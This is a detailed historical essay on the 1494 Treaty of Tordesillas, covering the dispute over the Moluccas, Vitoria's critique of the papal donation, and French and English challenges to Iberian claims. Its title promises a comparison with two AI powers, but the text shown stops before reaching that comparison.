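# The Treaty of Tordesillas and whether two leading AI powers could divide the world between them

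## The treaty of 1494 and how Spain and Portugal applied it

In 1494 Portugal and Castile, the largest kingdom of what is now Spain, divided between them the lands and seas that their ships were opening to Europeans. Columbus had returned from his first voyage in March 1493, and John II of Portugal claimed the islands that he had found for Castile. The two crowns' envoys signed the treaty on 7 June 1494 at Tordesillas, a town near Valladolid. Ferdinand and Isabella ratified it for Castile on 2 July and John II for Portugal on 5 September, both within the hundred days their negotiators had allowed. A year earlier, in grants known as the papal donation, Pope Alexander VI had given Castile the newly found lands west of a demarcation line. The line ran 100 leagues west of the Azores and the Cape Verde Islands, which King John thought far too close to the waters his ships used. The treaty moved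 the line to 370 leagues west of the Cape Verde Islands. Davenport's *European Treaties bearing on the History of the United States* (1917) prints the full text in Spanish and English. The treaty consists of four articles and a long closing passage of oaths, and nearly all of it concerns the two signatories' conduct toward each other. No article mentions France, England or any other third party.

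### The four articles

Under article 1 a straight line runs from pole to pole through the ocean, 370 leagues west of the Cape Verde Islands. A league was a mariner's unit of roughly six kilometres, whose exact length nobody had fixed. The negotiators let the surveyors measure by degrees or by any other method that seemed best and quickest, so long as the distance came to no more than 370 leagues. The University of Groningen's *The treaty of Tordesillas June 7 1494*, an abridged English text, omits the other methods because it cuts the sentence off at "calculated by degrees". Whatever Portuguese ships had found or would find east of the line belonged to Portugal for ever, and whatever Castilian ships found west of it belonged to Castile. A crown therefore had to find land on its side of the line to gain title to it. The article has no rule for an island that a French or English captain reached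 first.

Article 2 barred each crown from sending ships to the other's side of the line to explore, trade or conquer. If a ship came upon land there anyway, its crown had to hand the land over at once.

Castilian ships had to cross the Portuguese zone to reach the western one, so article 4 gave them free passage, provided that they kept to a direct course and took nothing on the way. The negotiators also had to allow for Columbus, who was in the Caribbean on his second voyage, making discoveries they could not know about. They set a cut-off of 20 June. Land that Castilian ships had found by then within the first 250 leagues west of the Cape Verde Islands went to Portugal. Land found by then in the remaining 120 leagues went to Castile, although it lay on the Portuguese side. The ordinary rule applied to land found after 20 June.

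For the survey, Article 3 required each crown to send one or two caravels (small ocean-going ships) to Grand Canary within ten months, with equal numbers of pilots, astrologers and sailors. Some of the Portuguese would travel in the Castilian ships and some of the Castilians in the Portuguese ones, so that they could study the winds and the height of the sun together. They would then sail due west from the Cape Verde Islands for 370 leagues. (The English version that Davenport reprints has 370 degrees, which is more than a full circle, but the Spanish has leagues.) There the experts would agree on the line's position and sign a record that neither crown could ever dispute. If the line crossed land, they would build a tower where it first touched land and continue the line with a row of markers, which no subject of either king was allowed to pass.

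Both crowns backed the treaty with heavy guarantees, pledging their own property and that of their subjects and accepting the penalties in their peace treaty of 1479. Their envoys swore on the Gospels never to ask the pope to release them from the oath, and not to use a release if he offered one unasked. They then asked the pope to confirm the agreement and to impose censures on anyone who broke it.

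The caravels meant to locate the line never sailed. In May 1495 Ferdinand and Isabella signed another agreement that postponed the voyage until someone found land near the line, because the ships would otherwise have nothing to mark. Experts were to meet on the frontier that September to agree on a method for locating the line, and both crowns were to require, under severe penalties, that every new sea chart show it. The two sides did not carry out the main provisions of this agreement either. Davenport finds no sign that either king planned an expedition to locate the line before 1512.

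Papal confirmation came twelve years after the treaty. By then Pedro Álvares Cabral had landed in Brazil (1500), other Portuguese captains had reached lands in the north-west Atlantic that Lisbon placed on its own side of the line, and the line had become valuable to Portugal. King Manuel of Portugal asked for the confirmation, and Pope Julius II granted it on 24 January 1506. Julius declared in the bull, a formal sealed decree, that he had no certain knowledge of the agreement, and he left it to the archbishop of Braga and the bishop of Viseu to approve it on his behalf and see that both kings observed it. Both men were Portuguese, and the archbishop had just led Manuel's embassy to Rome.

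### Where the line was

Turning 370 leagues into a meridian takes a short calculation. Iberian pilots counted either 16⅔ or 17½ leagues to a degree of longitude at the equator. Meridians draw together towards the poles, so at 17° N, the latitude of the northern Cape Verde Islands, a degree is only 0.956 times as long as at the equator (0.956 is the cosine of 17°). The distance in degrees is therefore:

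- at 16⅔ leagues: 370 ÷ (16⅔ × 0.956) = 23.2°
- at 17½ leagues: 370 ÷ (17½ × 0.956) = 22.1°

The starting point is also uncertain, because Article 1 names the Cape Verde Islands as a group, and the group spans about two and a half degrees of longitude. Adding the two distances to the modern longitudes of the easternmost and westernmost islands gives four different lines.

| Measured from | 16⅔ leagues to a degree | 17½ leagues to a degree |
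|---|---|---|
| Santo Antão, the westernmost island (25.2° W) | 48.4° W | 47.3° W |
| Boa Vista, the easternmost island (22.8° W) | 46.0° W | 44.9° W |

The extremes are three and a half degrees apart, or about 390 kilometres at the equator. The city of São Paulo, at 46.6° W, falls on the Portuguese side of the line in the upper row and on the Castilian side in the lower row.

Scholars' estimates of the line's position vary even more widely. Davenport, measuring from Santo Antão, puts it at about 46° W, which implies a shorter league than either in the table. In 1897 the historian Henry Harrisse reworked the estimates of the period one by one. He got 42½° W from the Cantino chart of 1502, the earliest surviving map that shows the line, and nearly 50° W from the chart that Diogo Ribeiro drew for Spain in 1529. Part of the difference comes from disagreement at the time about the size of the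 Earth. Jaime Ferrer, whom Ferdinand and Isabella consulted in 1495, assumed an Earth about a fifth too large.

Even if Spain and Portugal had agreed on the length of a league and the island to measure from, a pilot would have had no reliable way to tell when he had reached the line. He could find his latitude from the noon sun or the pole star. To find his longitude, he had to compare the time where he was with the time at the place he had left, since the Earth turns fifteen degrees an hour, and no clock kept good enough time at sea until the 1760s. The "degrees of the sun" in article 3 would have helped the caravels stay on their parallel, but to know how far along it they had sailed, the pilots would have had to add up their estimates of each day's run. A common error of a tenth would have misplaced the line by 37 leagues, or more than two degrees.

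Even so, the voyage could have ended the argument, because its signed record would have bound both crowns to a single line, accurate or not. Neither crown was in a hurry to fix the line. While it stayed vague, each could hope that the next discovery would fall on its own side, and Davenport notes that Portugal measured from different islands as its interests changed.

### The line on the far side of the world

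At first the treaty's vagueness caused little trouble, because Portuguese fleets sailed south and then east around Africa, Castilian fleets sailed west, and the two seldom met. The treaty drew a line through the Atlantic but set no boundary on the other side of the globe. That omission began to matter in 1511, when the Portuguese took Malacca, a major market in the spice trade. Soon afterwards their ships reached the Moluccas, the small islands, now in Indonesia, where the world's cloves grew. By 1512 there was a rumour that the Moluccas lay on Castile's side, and King Ferdinand was planning an expedition to seize them.

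Portugal turned to Rome again. On 3 November 1514 Pope Leo X, delighted with Manuel's victories in India and Morocco, issued a bull granting Portugal whatever it had taken or would take from unbelievers, from the African capes to the Indies and in any other region, even those then unknown. On this reading, the line applied only in the Atlantic, and a Portuguese captain sailing east could keep acquiring land past the halfway point of the globe.

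The Spanish government held that the line ran round the whole Earth and cut it in two. In 1518 Ferdinand Magellan, a Portuguese captain who felt that Manuel had treated him badly, persuaded the young King Charles that the Moluccas lay in the Castilian half and that he could reach them by sailing west. Magellan died on the way, but his ships reached the islands in November 1521, and the local rulers declared themselves vassals of Spain. The Portuguese destroyed the trading post the Spaniards were setting up and seized one of their ships. When the last vessel, the *Victoria*, stopped at the Cape Verde Islands on its way home, the Portuguese there arrested some of the crew, and the Portuguese king sent four caravels after the ship, but they failed to catch it. Its cargo of spices was very valuable, and Charles, by then also Emperor, at once began to fit out another fleet.

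The two governments then asked experts to settle the matter. Under a provisional treaty of February 1524, each side named three astrologers and three pilots to place the line, and three lawyers to decide who was in possession of the islands. Neither side was to send a trading fleet until the end of May. The commissioners met from 11 April on the frontier between Badajoz and Elvas but achieved nothing. The lawyers got stuck on procedure because neither side would appear as plaintiff and take on the burden of proof. The astrologers could not agree on the length of a degree. The Spaniards wanted to measure from the westernmost of the Cape Verde Islands and the Portuguese from the eastern ones. An eastern starting point gave Portugal less of Brazil, but it also moved the line's continuation in Asia east, which helped Portugal's claim to the Moluccas. The two sides' maps differed by 46 degrees,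 about an eighth of the globe, on the distance from the eastern Cape Verde Islands to the Moluccas.

Modern coordinates put the Moluccas on the Portuguese side, though neither country could have proved it at the time. Ternate, the main clove island, lies at 127.4° E. On the far side of the Earth, the four lines in the table fall between 131.6° E and 135.1° E, and even Ribeiro's very western line falls at about 130° E. The Philippines were also on the Portuguese side of every line.

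Spain sent a fresh fleet in July 1525. In 1526 negotiators drafted a scheme with umpires to break ties, but the crowns never concluded it. Charles's need for money ended the dispute. He was at war with France and wanted to travel to Italy for his coronation, and at the start of 1527 he considered offering Portugal his claim, either for sale or as security for a loan. At about the same time he tried, through the English ambassador, to interest Henry VIII in buying it, although England was not a party to the treaty.

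In the treaty of Zaragoza, which the two crowns' envoys concluded on 22 April 1529, Charles sold Portugal all his rights in the Moluccas for 350,000 gold ducats. Portugal was to pay 150,000 in Lisbon within about three weeks of the confirmed contract's arrival and the rest in Castile by the October fair at Medina del Campo. If Charles or his heirs ever returned the whole sum, the sale would lapse and each side would recover its earlier claim. The envoys drew a new line from pole to pole 297½ leagues, or 17 degrees, east of the islands. They left the longitude problem unsolved. The two kings would sign and seal matching copies of the master chart in Seville, and for as long as the contract lasted the Moluccas would count as lying where that chart showed them, whatever their true position.

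In 1523 Charles had promised the Cortes, the Castilian parliament, that he would not give up the spice trade, and in 1528 the Cortes had protested. John III of Portugal worried that a sale without the Cortes's consent might not hold, but lawyers on Charles's own council found that he did not need it. In 1548 the Cortes was still petitioning for the realm to buy the islands back, even if only for six years of trade.

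### Trespass and abandonment

The Zaragoza line put the Philippines well inside the Portuguese zone, but Spain colonised them anyway. When Ruy López de Villalobos arrived from Mexico in 1542–43, the Portuguese governor of the Moluccas protested and demanded that he leave. Portugal protested again in 1568 against Miguel López de Legazpi's settlement, with no effect. The dispute subsided in 1580, when the king of Spain also took the Portuguese crown, and resumed after the crowns separated in 1640.

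Portugal did much the same in South America, on a larger scale. Slave-hunters and gold-seekers from São Paulo pushed west and south-west, and in the north traders and missionaries went up the Amazon. The crown then created new provinces, including Mato Grosso, which lies entirely west of all four lines in the table.

In 1750 Spain and Portugal annulled the demarcation lines of 1493, 1494 and 1529 in the Treaty of Madrid. They agreed on the principle that each side should keep what it held, so Spain kept the Philippines and Portugal kept most of the Amazon basin. They drew the new boundary along rivers and mountains, which surveyors could find. Portugal gave up any claim to a refund of what it had paid at Zaragoza. Spain was also to get the Portuguese colony of Sacramento, on the River Plate, in exchange for seven Jesuit missions east of the Uruguay River. The Guaraní who lived in the missions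 refused to move, fought a war over it in 1756, and helped to end the treaty in 1761. A new agreement in 1777 restored most of its terms.

### Did it work between the two of them?

Historians often write that Spain and Portugal largely respected the treaty, and there is good evidence for it. The two crowns had fought over the throne of Castile and the trade of Guinea, on the West African coast, in the 1470s, but after 1479 they stayed at peace for a century. In Brazil, Vicente Yáñez Pinzón took formal possession for Castile nearly three months before Cabral landed, yet Castile let the coast go to Portugal. A Portuguese protest stopped another voyage that Pinzón was planning in 1506. Charles held back his second spice fleet during the talks of 1523 and 1524, and when they failed he took money instead of going to war.

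It is harder to judge how much of this the treaty explains. Obeying it was easy while the two sea routes ran in opposite directions. Where the routes met, in the Moluccas, Spanish and Portuguese forces fought, and the dispute lasted most of a decade. The line did not stop either side from moving into land that the other could not or would not defend. The sixty years from 1580 are no test of the treaty, because the same king ruled both countries. The two crowns also did not reliably cooperate against outsiders. In 1536 Portugal opened its harbours to French raiders who were hunting Spanish treasure ships, in the hope of sparing its own ships, although by 1552 the two crowns were arranging to protect their fleets jointly. On balance, the treaty gave them a procedure and a habit of negotiating, which did not prevent trespass but kept it from turning into war.

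### The claim against everyone else

Spain and Portugal could cite the treaty against each other because both had signed it. They needed other grounds against the French and Dutch, who had not. They had four, which together made a more serious case than later Protestant mockery suggests.

Spain and Portugal relied first on the papal donation. Medieval church lawyers, above all the thirteenth-century cardinal Hostiensis, had taught that lordship over unbelievers passed to Christ when he came, and from him to the popes, who could grant it to others. In 1494 every king in western Europe was a Catholic, and only the pope claimed authority over all of them. Leo X's bull of 1514 forbade all Christians, expressly including emperors and kings, to interfere with what he had granted Portugal.

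The two crowns also claimed lands by discovery, since under Roman law a thing without an owner belongs to whoever takes it first. Another argument was that the popes had given the lands so that someone would convert the people in them, and a single crown in each region could be held to that duty, whereas rival fleets would quarrel in front of the converts. The last argument concerned cost. Portugal had paid for voyages down the African coast for decades before they made much profit. Leo's bull of 1514 dwells on Manuel's effort and expense, and justifies rewarding him on the grounds that a generous return, in this case exclusive trade, would make others readier to undertake similar work. On this argument, nobody would have paid to make the charts if anyone could follow them for free.

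The signatories had damaged several of these grounds themselves. They moved the pope's line 270 leagues by private agreement and asked for his approval afterwards, though they had no right to move it if their title came from his gift. Discovery could not support a claim to lands that nobody had seen, and those made up most of what they divided in 1494. In the quarrel over the Moluccas, Charles's side undercut discovery altogether by arguing that even if Portuguese ships had sighted the islands first, they had not effectually found them, because they had not taken possession. French and English lawyers could use almost the same argument against both crowns. The argument from cost is the strongest, since it does not depend on the pope, but it justifies a reward in some proportion to the outlay, and half the world for ever is hard to defend on that basis.

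In practice the crowns relied on permits and armed force. In 1503 Castile founded the House of Trade in Seville, which licensed the ships, pilots and passengers that went to the Indies. Foreigners could not legally take part. When French raiders began attacking returning ships, the crown made merchant ships sail together, and by the 1560s it was running two guarded fleets a year, one to Mexico and one to the isthmus of Panama. Portugal ran the spice trade through a royal house in Lisbon and sent a yearly fleet round the Cape of Good Hope. In the Indian Ocean its captains sold passes to Asian merchants and seized ships that sailed without one. In 1529 the two crowns also worked out how to police each other's imports. A draft of the Zaragoza treaty, most of which survived in some form in the final text, had officials impound suspect spices until they knew whose lands the cargo came from. These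 measures gave each crown firm control over its own subjects, who had to pass through Seville or Lisbon, but not over ships from Dieppe or Plymouth, which called at neither port.

### Vitoria's objection

The most damaging criticism of the donation came from a Spaniard, Francisco de Vitoria, a Dominican friar who held the leading chair of theology at Salamanca. In January 1539 he gave a lecture, *De Indis* ("On the Indians"), on whether Spain had any right to rule the peoples of America. He went through the usual titles and rejected most of them. He argued that the pope has power over worldly affairs only as far as spiritual ends require, and has none over unbelievers. Even if the pope did have temporal power over the whole world, he could not give it to princes. The donation therefore conveyed no dominion, and the Indians did no wrong in refusing to recognise it. Vitoria also rejected discovery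 as a title, because the law of first taking applies to things without an owner, and the Indians owned their lands, publicly and privately, before any Spaniard came. In his view, finding the Indians gave Spain no more title than the Indians would have had if they had found Spain.

Vitoria's views on excluding other Europeans were much more favorable to his king than his views on conquest. He held that the pope may entrust preaching in a region to one nation and forbid it to others. In his view, the pope may also forbid the others to trade there if that helps the mission, because competing Christians would get in each other's way. Vitoria added that Spain had paid for the voyages and made the discovery, and so could justly enjoy the benefits alone. This version of the Iberian case drops its largest claim and keeps a monopoly of access granted for a purpose, which anyone could challenge by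 showing that the monopoly does not serve that purpose. Vitoria also derived Spain's right to be in America at all from a general human right to travel and trade without harming the inhabitants, and it is not obvious why a Frenchman should have less of that right than a Castilian.

In November 1539 Charles ordered the prior of Vitoria's convent by letter to stop the friars from debating the crown's title to the Indies and to collect whatever they had written about it. Vitoria's lecture was printed in 1557, eleven years after his death, and in 1609 the Dutch lawyer Hugo Grotius quoted it in arguing that Portugal could not keep the Dutch out of the East Indies trade.

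## France and the claim that only occupied land is owned

French captains were trading on both sides of the demarcation line before the French court had worked out a legal defence for them. The defence took shape under Francis I, who reigned from 1515 to 1547. He and later ministers held that the sea was common to everyone, so no king could close a route across it. They also held that the pope had only spiritual authority and could not give away kingdoms, so the papal donation did not bind a king who had never consented to it. Finally, they held that title came from effective occupation, so a ruler owned only the land he actually held.

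Occupation was the most useful part of the argument because it let France accept that Mexico and Peru were Spanish and still send ships to the long coasts where no Spaniard lived. In a letter that Davenport prints, Philip II's envoys to the peace talks of 1559 reported that the French would not keep their subjects out of places that had been discovered but obeyed neither Castile nor Portugal. Anyone on the spot could check whether a place obeyed a king. The treaty of 1494 had treated discovery as enough to establish a claim.

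The rule also weakened France's own claims. Jacques Cartier, a pilot from Saint-Malo, raised a cross on the Gulf of St Lawrence in 1534, much as Iberian captains did on their coasts, but a cross without settlers is closer to discovery than to occupation. After the French settlers in Canada went home in 1543, under his own rule, their king had no better title there than anyone else.

Historians have usually supposed that France treated North America as unowned land and claimed it by discovery. Slattery (1986), in *Did France Claim Canada Upon 'Discovery'?*, argues that the French crown saw itself as conquering the land and did not pretend that it was legally empty. This view suited France, because a Frenchman could point to independent peoples in regions that Spain and Portugal said they ruled. Vitoria had also relied on the Indians' ownership of their land, but he used it to limit what his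 own king could do, whereas the French used it only against their rivals. If Slattery is right, the French argument refuted Spain's claim to Canada but did not establish France's own.

### Adam's will and the pope's opinion

In the autumn of 1540 Francis commissioned Cartier to return to the St Lawrence and found a colony, and Charles V's diplomats protested. Francis is supposed to have answered that the sun shone for him as it did for others, and that he would like to see the clause in Adam's will that shut him out of a share of the world. The legal point of the joke is that if all kings inherit the earth from Adam, each has a share unless a will says otherwise, and Spain has to prove that such a will exists.

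Histories often print the remark as a direct quotation. Paul Hoffman's *Diplomacy and the Papal Donation 1493-1585* (1973) traced it to a letter that the Cardinal of Toledo wrote to Charles on 27 January 1541. The cardinal had apparently learned of it from Charles's secretary, Francisco de los Cobos, who had it from sources at the French court. The substance is believable, because Francis had already declared for free navigation in 1528 and 1533, but the wording may be his or that of someone who passed it on.

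Francis met Pope Clement VII at Marseilles in 1533, when the pope's young kinswoman Catherine de' Medici married Francis's second son. Another story is that Clement told him there that Alexander VI's bulls covered only lands already known in 1493, not lands that other crowns found later. This story would matter more if it were true, because a pope would have freed a Catholic king to explore in the west a few months before Cartier first sailed.

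Samuel Eliot Morison, the American naval historian, repeated the story in 1971. Hoffman traced his reference to a 1931 article, and from there to a genealogy of the Le Veneur family dated 1723, 190 years after the meeting. He found nothing in the standard literature to support the story and could not confirm it himself. The family had a reason to like it, since it gives their ancestor Jean Le Veneur, a bishop, a large part in Cartier's success. The supposed opinion also fits poorly with Alexander's grant of May 1493, which covered the lands west of his line in general and excepted only those that another Christian prince had possessed before Christmas 1492. Until someone finds a better source, the story should not count as evidence of what any pope thought.

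### Ships, raids and colonies

In the first years of the sixteenth century, Breton, Norman and Gascon captains fished off Newfoundland, which Portugal claimed, and cruised to the Antilles and the African coast. Before 1515 French merchants traded regularly with Brazil, where they bought the red dyewood that gave the country its name. By 1529 a French expedition had reached Sumatra.

Treasure from the Americas attracted French raiders. In the early 1520s Jean Fleury, a captain working for the Dieppe shipowner Jean Ango, captured ships carrying Hernán Cortés's spoils home from Mexico. The Cortes of Castile complained of French raids in 1523 and again in 1525. Portugal suffered as well, and in 1531 Charles intervened on its behalf in a quarrel over French letters of marque, the licences under which captains seized foreign ships to recover earlier losses. The worst single attack was on Spain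 in 1555, when Jacques de Sores, a French Protestant, captured and sacked Havana.

French exploration worried the Iberian crowns for a different reason, because settlers might follow the explorers. Giovanni da Verrazzano, a Florentine in Francis's service, followed the North American coast from the Carolinas to Newfoundland in 1524. Several historians have written that Spain knew of the voyage, but Hoffman traced their footnotes back through earlier books and found that they led to no original document.

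Spain knew about Cartier's voyages. He explored the Gulf of St Lawrence in 1534, wintered near the site of Quebec in 1535–36, and returned in 1541 with the advance party for a colony under Jean-François de La Roque de Roberval. The Council of the Indies, which governed Spanish America, sent a spy to France to find out what ships Cartier had and where he was going. Charles sent a caravel to search around Newfoundland and asked the king of Portugal to help keep the French out, but he refused. The colony failed without Spanish intervention. Cartier left for home in 1542 against Roberval's orders, carrying worthless minerals he had mistaken for gold and diamonds, and Roberval gave up a year later.

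The Iberian crowns did use force against colonies nearer to what they valued. A French post set up in Brazil in 1530 did not last long. In 1555 Nicolas Durand de Villegagnon, a naval officer, occupied an island in the bay of Rio de Janeiro with the support of Gaspard de Coligny, the admiral of France. The Portuguese governor Mem de Sá captured the island's fort in 1560, and his forces drove the last Frenchmen from the bay in 1567.

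Coligny then backed settlements in Florida. Jean Ribault left a small garrison in what is now South Carolina in 1562, but the men soon abandoned it. In 1564 René de Laudonnière built Fort Caroline near the mouth of the St Johns River, close to the route by which Spanish treasure fleets sailed home. Philip II sent Pedro Menéndez de Avilés, who stormed the fort in September 1565 and killed most of the men in it. Ribault had come back with reinforcements, but a storm wrecked his ships down the coast. Menéndez killed him and most of the survivors after they surrendered. The French court protested through the winter but did not go to war. In 1568 a Gascon captain, Dominique de Gourgues, took revenge in a private venture.

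These episodes fit the French theory in one respect, because Spain and Portugal kept Florida and Brazil by putting soldiers there rather than trusting the papal donation to keep the French out.

### The admiral's pension and the treaty of 1536

Francis did not follow his own theory consistently. Portugal's friendship was useful in his long war with Charles, and he had to weigh it against what his subjects earned by robbing Portuguese ships. Portugal also paid a pension to Philippe de Chabot, admiral of France before Coligny, while he was negotiating with the Portuguese. A Venetian ambassador noted in 1535 that the talks were dragging on because the Portuguese envoy kept giving the admiral rich presents.

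The articles that came out of the talks, dated at Lyons on 14 July 1536, dealt mainly with neutral shipping. Davenport was apparently the first to print them in full. Portuguese merchants could trade safely during the war if a French ambassador certified that their ships and cargoes were not enemy property. Without the certificate, a Portuguese ship found carrying Spanish goods was lawful prize, along with its cargo. No one was to capture ships inside Portuguese harbours. On the high seas the French could take anything from their enemies, and article 10 allowed them to bring captured ships into Portuguese ports and sell them there.

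Since the enemy was Spain, the article gave French raiders a market and a base in the Azores and Madeira, on the fleets' route home from America. Portuguese harbours had already sheltered French ships, and Ferdinand of Spain had complained about it in 1512. In February 1537 Charles told his ambassador in Lisbon to protest that these harbours were the main cause of his losses at sea.

In return, Francis forbade his subjects in 1537, 1538 and 1539 to sail to Brazil, Guinea or any other land the Portuguese had discovered. By using the word "discovered", he accepted, in Portugal's favour, that discovery gives title to land, which French ministers usually denied. He lifted the ban in 1540, when Chabot's dealings with the Portuguese ambassador came to light, and French captains at once began fitting out ships for Brazil.

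Francis had his own reasons to want Portuguese neutrality, and he might have signed the treaty without Chabot's advice. But Portugal's money reached Chabot, the minister responsible for ships and harbours, and the prohibition did not last beyond his disgrace. Portugal kept many French ships away from Brazil for three years with a pension and a treaty, which probably cost it less than a fleet would have.

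### The bargains of 1544 and 1556

Charles tried to get his own promise from Francis. In November 1537, while preparing for talks with France, he asked his ministers whether the treaty should include an article barring Francis from any undertaking in the Indies. The truce that followed in 1538 apparently did not mention the subject, and in 1540 the two sides disagreed about what the truce allowed.

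Charles's next chance came in 1544, after his army had marched towards Paris. On 18 September, the day of the peace of Crépy, the French commissioners signed a separate article on the Indies. It began with Charles's position that all lands there, discovered or still to be discovered, belonged to him and the king of Portugal under the division in their treaties, and it did not mention the papal donation. Francis promised that he and his successors would leave the two monarchs in peaceful possession and attempt no enterprise of any kind there, though he did not say that the claim was sound. In return, French subjects could go to the Indies to trade, and any who used violence would be punished in the place where they were found guilty.

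Charles had come to prefer French merchants to French colonists, but his councils in Spain disagreed. The Council of the Indies thought Frenchmen would not follow the trade rules. It advised that if Charles had to let them in, they should obey the Castilian law against exporting gold and silver, even as payment for goods, and should call at Cadiz or Sanlúcar on the way home. French merchants had little reason to go if they could not bring back silver. John III of Portugal objected that the French sailed in armed ships, partly to trade and partly to rob in greater safety. The president of the Council of the Indies was willing to accept the article with changes, but the opposition was too strong, and it seems nobody ever ratified the article.

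In 1545, at Charles's demand, Francis nevertheless forbade his subjects to go to Spain's overseas possessions. This may be why Mattingly (1963), in *No Peace beyond what Line?*, writes that Francis agreed at Crépy in 1544 to forbid them to sail to the Indies, but the article that Davenport printed allows them to go as merchants. The Crépy agreement was the only one of these bargains that offered the outsiders a lawful share of the trade, and it failed because the signatories would not grant that share.

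France conceded more in the five-year truce of Vaucelles on 5 February 1556. Under another separate article, French subjects could not sail to Philip's Indies or trade there without his express permission. If they did, the Spaniards could treat them as enemies without breaking the truce. According to Simon Renard, a negotiator on the Spanish side, the French agreed with great difficulty and protested that merchants had been allowed to go there before. One of the two French commissioners who signed was Admiral Coligny, whose protégé Villegagnon had landed at Rio three months earlier. Rio lay in the Portuguese zone, so the colony did not break the letter of the article, but it shows how little Coligny meant to give up.

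The war started again within a year. In the mid-seventeenth century, Spanish writers were still citing the Vaucelles article as proof that the French had renounced America. Davenport calls this a weak argument, because the promise belonged to a truce meant to last only five years. After 1556 Spain could not get France to repeat the promise.

### Cateau-Cambrésis and the lines of amity

The question came up again in the peace negotiations that began in October 1558 and led to the treaty of Cateau-Cambrésis on 3 April 1559. Philip thought it very important, and the Council of the Indies advised him to demand that France give up all its claims in the Indies.

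His envoys relied on the bulls of Alexander VI and Julius II and on the money and labour that Spain had spent. They added that the Christian princes had once been invited to contribute to the cost of discovery, so those who had paid nothing should not now enjoy the results. They also wanted Villegagnon recalled. The French answered that the sea was common and offered Philip a choice. They would stay away from lands that he and the king of Portugal actually possessed, or the treaty could leave out the Indies, as earlier treaties had done, leaving Spain free to punish any Frenchman it caught doing wrong.

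Philip rejected the first offer, a promise limited to lands in his possession. It would have protected every Spanish town in America, but it would also have implied that the rest was open to others. He instead accepted a treaty that does not mention the Indies.

Historians have puzzled over what the two sides said to each other instead. According to J. A. Williamson's biography of the English slave trader John Hawkins, the negotiators agreed verbally on two "lines of amity", the Tropic of Cancer and the meridian of Ferro, the westernmost of the Canary Islands. The parties would be bound by the treaty on the European side of both lines and would disregard it beyond them. Mattingly began his inquiry with this passage. Davenport had told a similar story in 1917, though more cautiously, with an "apparently", and she noted that nobody had found the wording.

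The evidence from 1559 is thinner than either account suggests. In their letter of 13 March, the Spanish envoys reported that they could not persuade the French to accept any limits. They then told the French that Spain would try to sink any ships that came, even in peacetime, and that nobody could call this a breach of the treaties. This was a one-sided warning that mentioned no meridian or tropic. The letter ends with the parties about to try again and a Portuguese lawyer starting work that night on an article, which never entered the treaty.

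The talks also continued after the peace. Hoffman's references include a 1559 draft ban on French voyages to the Indies, a French proposal that Philip had received by October, and letters on the subject as late as February 1560. This suggests that the diplomats had not already settled the matter by dividing the ocean.

Another document, which Davenport dates to about 1565, seems to come from a member of the Council of the Indies recalling the negotiations. He remembered that the French had promised not to touch lands the king possessed, but had said that nobody should hinder them in other lands or on the sea, and that they would not let anyone deprive them of the sea and the sky. He did not mention any lines, although Spain was then dealing with the French in Florida and an agreed line would have been worth citing. He did offer to have the old papers searched.

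Hoffman's earliest source for the two classic lines is a 1588 protest in which French captains told their king that Spaniards and Portuguese were attacking any vessel they met west of the meridian and south of the tropic. Mattingly claimed to have seen a document of 1580 but gave no reference. In 1604 Henry IV of France wrote that his subjects had kept up their voyages since 1559, although the peace did not mention them. He said that the Spaniards had treated them as enemies when they met beyond the line, that the French had done the same in return, and that neither government had thought the peace broken. His letter is good evidence of the custom, but he wrote it forty-five years after the treaty and does not say that anyone agreed on a line in 1559.

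Most likely, the negotiators of 1559 accepted an understanding that fighting in the Indies would not count as war in Europe, and sailors and diplomats later gave it geographical boundaries. Those boundaries were also uncertain. Davenport describes the lawless region as west of the meridian and south of the tropic. If a place had to be past both lines to lose the treaty's protection, the treaty still covered Fort Caroline when Menéndez attacked it, because the fort was north of the tropic, at about 30° N. In Williamson's version, being past either line was enough, so the treaty did not protect the fort.

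The two countries disagreed about where the meridian ran. The Spaniards put it in the Azores, and the French put it at Ferro, at least seven degrees further east. According to Williamson, the French meridian left the treasure fleets open to attack in the waters around the Azores, where raiders waited for them, while the Spanish one kept the last stretch of the voyage home under the treaty. Spain had once left its line with Portugal vague, and it was again arguing over where a line in the Atlantic began.

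### France during the civil wars

Civil war between Catholics and Protestants broke out in France in 1562 and lasted, with pauses, until 1598. Most of the French captains who sailed to the Indies were Protestants, and Coligny and other Protestant leaders wanted to cut off the American silver that paid for Philip's armies. In 1584 Philippe Duplessis-Mornay, an adviser to the Protestant leader Henry of Navarre, submitted a plan to the king for seizing the treasure fleet and occupying the isthmus of Panama. Catherine de' Medici, the queen mother, had already sent ships to the Azores to support Dom António, a claimant to the Portuguese throne who had promised her Brazil, but the Spaniards defeated them.

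Philip found allies among the French Catholics. In the treaty of Joinville of January 1585, the Duke of Guise and the other leaders of the Catholic League promised to stop French voyages to the Indies and the Azores, and Philip promised them 50,000 crowns a month for their war. The League never controlled enough of France to keep its promise. After the murder of Henry III in 1589, Philip offered to open the trade of Peru and his other conquests to French merchants, alone or in partnership with Spaniards and Portuguese. In return he wanted the League to recognise him as protector of France and to marry his daughter to a French prince who would inherit the crown. The French did not accept. Philip had offered far more than his father's councils had refused in 1544, but he had also asked for far more in return.

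Henry of Navarre won the throne as Henry IV and made peace with Spain at Vervins in 1598. The two governments reached no better understanding about the Indies than they had in 1559.

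## England and the right to trade where Spain held nothing

On 5 March 1496, less than two years after the signing at Tordesillas, Henry VII of England gave the Venetian navigator John Cabot a patent, or royal licence, to look for new lands. The University of Bristol's *First Letters Patent granted by Henry VII to John Cabot* (2004) has the full text in English. Cabot and his three sons could take five ships, at their own expense, into the "eastern, western and northern sea". They could occupy any land of "heathens and infidels" that no Christian had known, and would hold it as the king's vassals. They had to bring their cargoes to Bristol, where they paid no customs but owed Henry a fifth of the profit. Any other English subject who visited the new lands without the Cabots' permission could lose his ship and goods.

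The patent does not mention the pope, the treaty or either Iberian crown. Henry left out the southern sea, which kept Cabot away from the routes that Castile and Portugal were using, and limited him to unknown lands, which kept him away from what they had already found. But he opened the western sea to him, although the treaty had reserved whatever lay beyond the line for Castile to find. Henry respected Spain's existing discoveries without accepting that Portugal's promise to leave it the rest applied to him. His grant was very like the Iberian ones, since title came from finding a place first and the finder got a monopoly. Cabot reached North America in 1497. A year later a Spanish envoy, Pedro de Ayala, told Henry that the land was Spain's, and reported that the king did not accept the claim.

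### Why England waited

Bristol ships went back for a few years, but no English ruler pressed the matter for half a century. For most of that time England was on Spain's side against France, so an English captain who robbed a Spanish ship embarrassed his king rather than helping him, as a French captain would. English merchants also had trade to lose. Some lived in Andalusia and sent goods to America through Seville, and the main market for English cloth was Antwerp, which Charles V ruled.

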